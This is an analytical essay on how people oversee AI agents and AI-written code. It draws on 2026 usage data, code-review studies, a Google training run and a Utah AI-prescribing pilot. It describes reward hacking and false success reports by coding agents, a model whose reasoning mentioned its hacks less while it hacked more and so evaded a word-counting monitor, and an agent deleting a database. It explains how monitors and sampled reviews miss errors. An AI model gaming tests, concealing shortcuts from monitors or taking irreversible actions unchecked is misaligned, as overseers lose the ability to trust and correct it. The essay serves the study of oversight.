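The fullest usage data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, so the models are now old. Much of the data concerns Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn begins when Claude starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months.

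Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can let it run without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic takes this to mean that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. This is plausible and counts against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. But a beginner who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting the agent, so the 5 percent understates how often beginners step in. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more input.

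In Anthropic's sample, users made 32 percent of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some interrupted because they already had all the help they needed. If these shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to inform or correct the agent in about three turns out of 100.

The records show only when a person stepped in, so nobody can tell from them how many turns needed correcting. They are least useful for false completion reports, because once the agent has reported that it is done, there is nothing left to interrupt.

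Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 35 percent of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 13 percent to clarify a vague request and 12 percent to ask for missing credentials or access. An agent that asks, like a model that abstains from answering, alerts its user that they need to do something.

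Claude stops to ask more often on harder tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of when it is unsure. But Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent that asked about file names and then deleted a database without asking could stop as often overall as one that asked only when it mattered.

The programmer Simon Willison argues that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe. He is probably right, but the 93 percent approval rate for agents' permission requests cited in the newsletter Resilient Cyber doesn't prove it. If 93 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful supervisor will approve 93. Testing his claim would require knowing what share of harmful requests people approve.

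Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual tool uses by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of tool uses on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the records sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 percent of the actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person who noticed an error in one of these actions afterwards would have been too late to undo it.

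### Twice the code and no more reversals

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against the simple prediction that, if AI-written code looks as good as correct code and people check less of it, more faulty changes will get through and developers will have to undo more of them.

One study examined a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

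Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 percent of them as AI-written. Yet the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

Human review had meanwhile become much thinner:

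| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The total number of pull requests also grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so the number without human review rose faster than their share of the total. For every 100 pull requests the company had handled before, about 11 had no human review. It later handled about 310, of which about 99 had none. Automated reviewers may have caught many of the faults that people would have caught, which could help explain why the revert rate stayed flat.

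Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem with it. A company might merge 1,000 changes a month, 20 of them faulty, and revert the ten faulty ones that people notice. If it later merges 2,000 a month, 60 of them faulty, and reverts the 20 that people notice, its revert rate is still 1 percent, but the number of unnoticed faulty changes has risen from ten to 40.

The revert rate still reflects errors with obvious effects. People notice a change that crashes the product whether or not anyone reviewed it, so a large increase in such changes should have raised the rate. A security hole or a slightly wrong calculation could stay in the code for months without anyone reverting it.

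He and colleagues similarly conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop. They note that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or how hard the code is to maintain. Less reassuringly, they estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. The company was also unusually keen on AI, and developers chose when to adopt it.

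Thin review also occurs outside this company. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written jointly by humans and AI were closed without an explicit review. Changes from contributors with little ownership of the code should get more scrutiny than those from core members, but they got less and went through faster.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference in AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people whose work gets little review may account for much of it.

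### Fewer mentions of shortcuts, but more shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a supervisor or another AI system can read this text for signs of trouble. It can expose reward hacking, in which a model earns credit for a task without doing what the task was meant to require. For example, a coding agent might write a program that recognises its tests and prints the expected answers. If the agent then reports success, its user has a false report that the passing tests appear to confirm.

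Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how Google accidentally made a model's written reasoning a weaker signal of shortcuts. In one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also affected the written reasoning, so the model could reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the detailed figures. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggested hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

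Treating the 26 percent as growth in the number of hacks gives a rough picture, scaled to 100 hacks at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a 61 percent fall even though the problem had grown. The stall warning on Air France Flight 447 was similarly misleading when it stopped sounding because the stall had become so deep.

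The penalty probably caused the decline in the model's mentions of hacking, because they stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning. The affected run was small and not part of any production model. At its end, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks, so reading the reasoning was still useful, but the absence of suspicious text was much weaker evidence that nothing was wrong than before. Google gives the run as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

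*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That would be an improvement, since supervisors would have fewer shortcuts to catch. But as Google's run shows, a fall in cheating is convincing only if the test checks what the model did as well as what it wrote.

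### Checking without waiting for a cue

A supervisor can also check on a schedule, even when nothing looks wrong. Utah is trying this with an AI system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments. According to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026), the one-year pilot covers initial prescriptions for topical treatments.

Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of review:

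1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions after the AI has made them.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

None of these checks depends on the AI signalling doubt or a patient complaining. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and bars it from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service. The agreement also states that it is not a state endorsement.

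The move to sampling saves a great deal of work, but it changes what the physician can find. Suppose 1 percent of the AI's decisions are wrong, and a physician checks 50 chosen at random each week. (Both numbers are made up.) Each decision has a 99 percent chance of being right, so the chance that all 50 are right is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

The sample therefore contains no error in about 60 percent of weeks. The result depends heavily on the true error rate and on how many weeks of samples the physician considers together.

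| True error rate | Chance that 50 decisions contain no error | Chance that 200 decisions (four weeks) contain no error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% |
| 1% | 61% | 13% |
| 5% | 8% | Less than 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.5% | Practically zero |

A weekly sample of 50 would therefore reveal a system that had gone badly wrong, but one week without errors would do little to show whether the error rate is 0.1 or 1 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error at a 1 percent rate, the physician would need to check about 300 decisions, which would take six weeks.

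The same arithmetic supports starting with fuller review. With one decision per patient and a 1 percent error rate, there is a 37 percent chance that the first 100 decisions contain no error, so a perfect record would be weak evidence that the error rate is lower. The chance that the first 500 contain no error is below 1 percent.

These calculations assume that the physician recognises every error, which Manzey's experiments give good reason to doubt. If they recognise only 60 percent, the chance of finding no errors in a week rises from about 60 to 74 percent. Having the physician choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice might help, because a plausible prescription would then be less likely to influence their judgement.

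Even perfect sampling misses most individual errors. If the system makes 1,000 decisions a week and ten are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain 0.5 errors on average, and the other 9.5 will reach patients. The sample is mainly useful for deciding whether to stop or change the system. Unlike a check of only the outputs flagged by a warning, a random sample also includes errors that look normal.

Reviewing a weekly sample works best when mistakes cause harm slowly. A physician who finds an unsuitable acne cream in the sample can often still contact the patient and change the prescription. A weekly sample of an agent's database commands would have come too late to prevent the deletion at Replit. For actions like that, a supervisor needs to check before the agent acts or have a backup ready.
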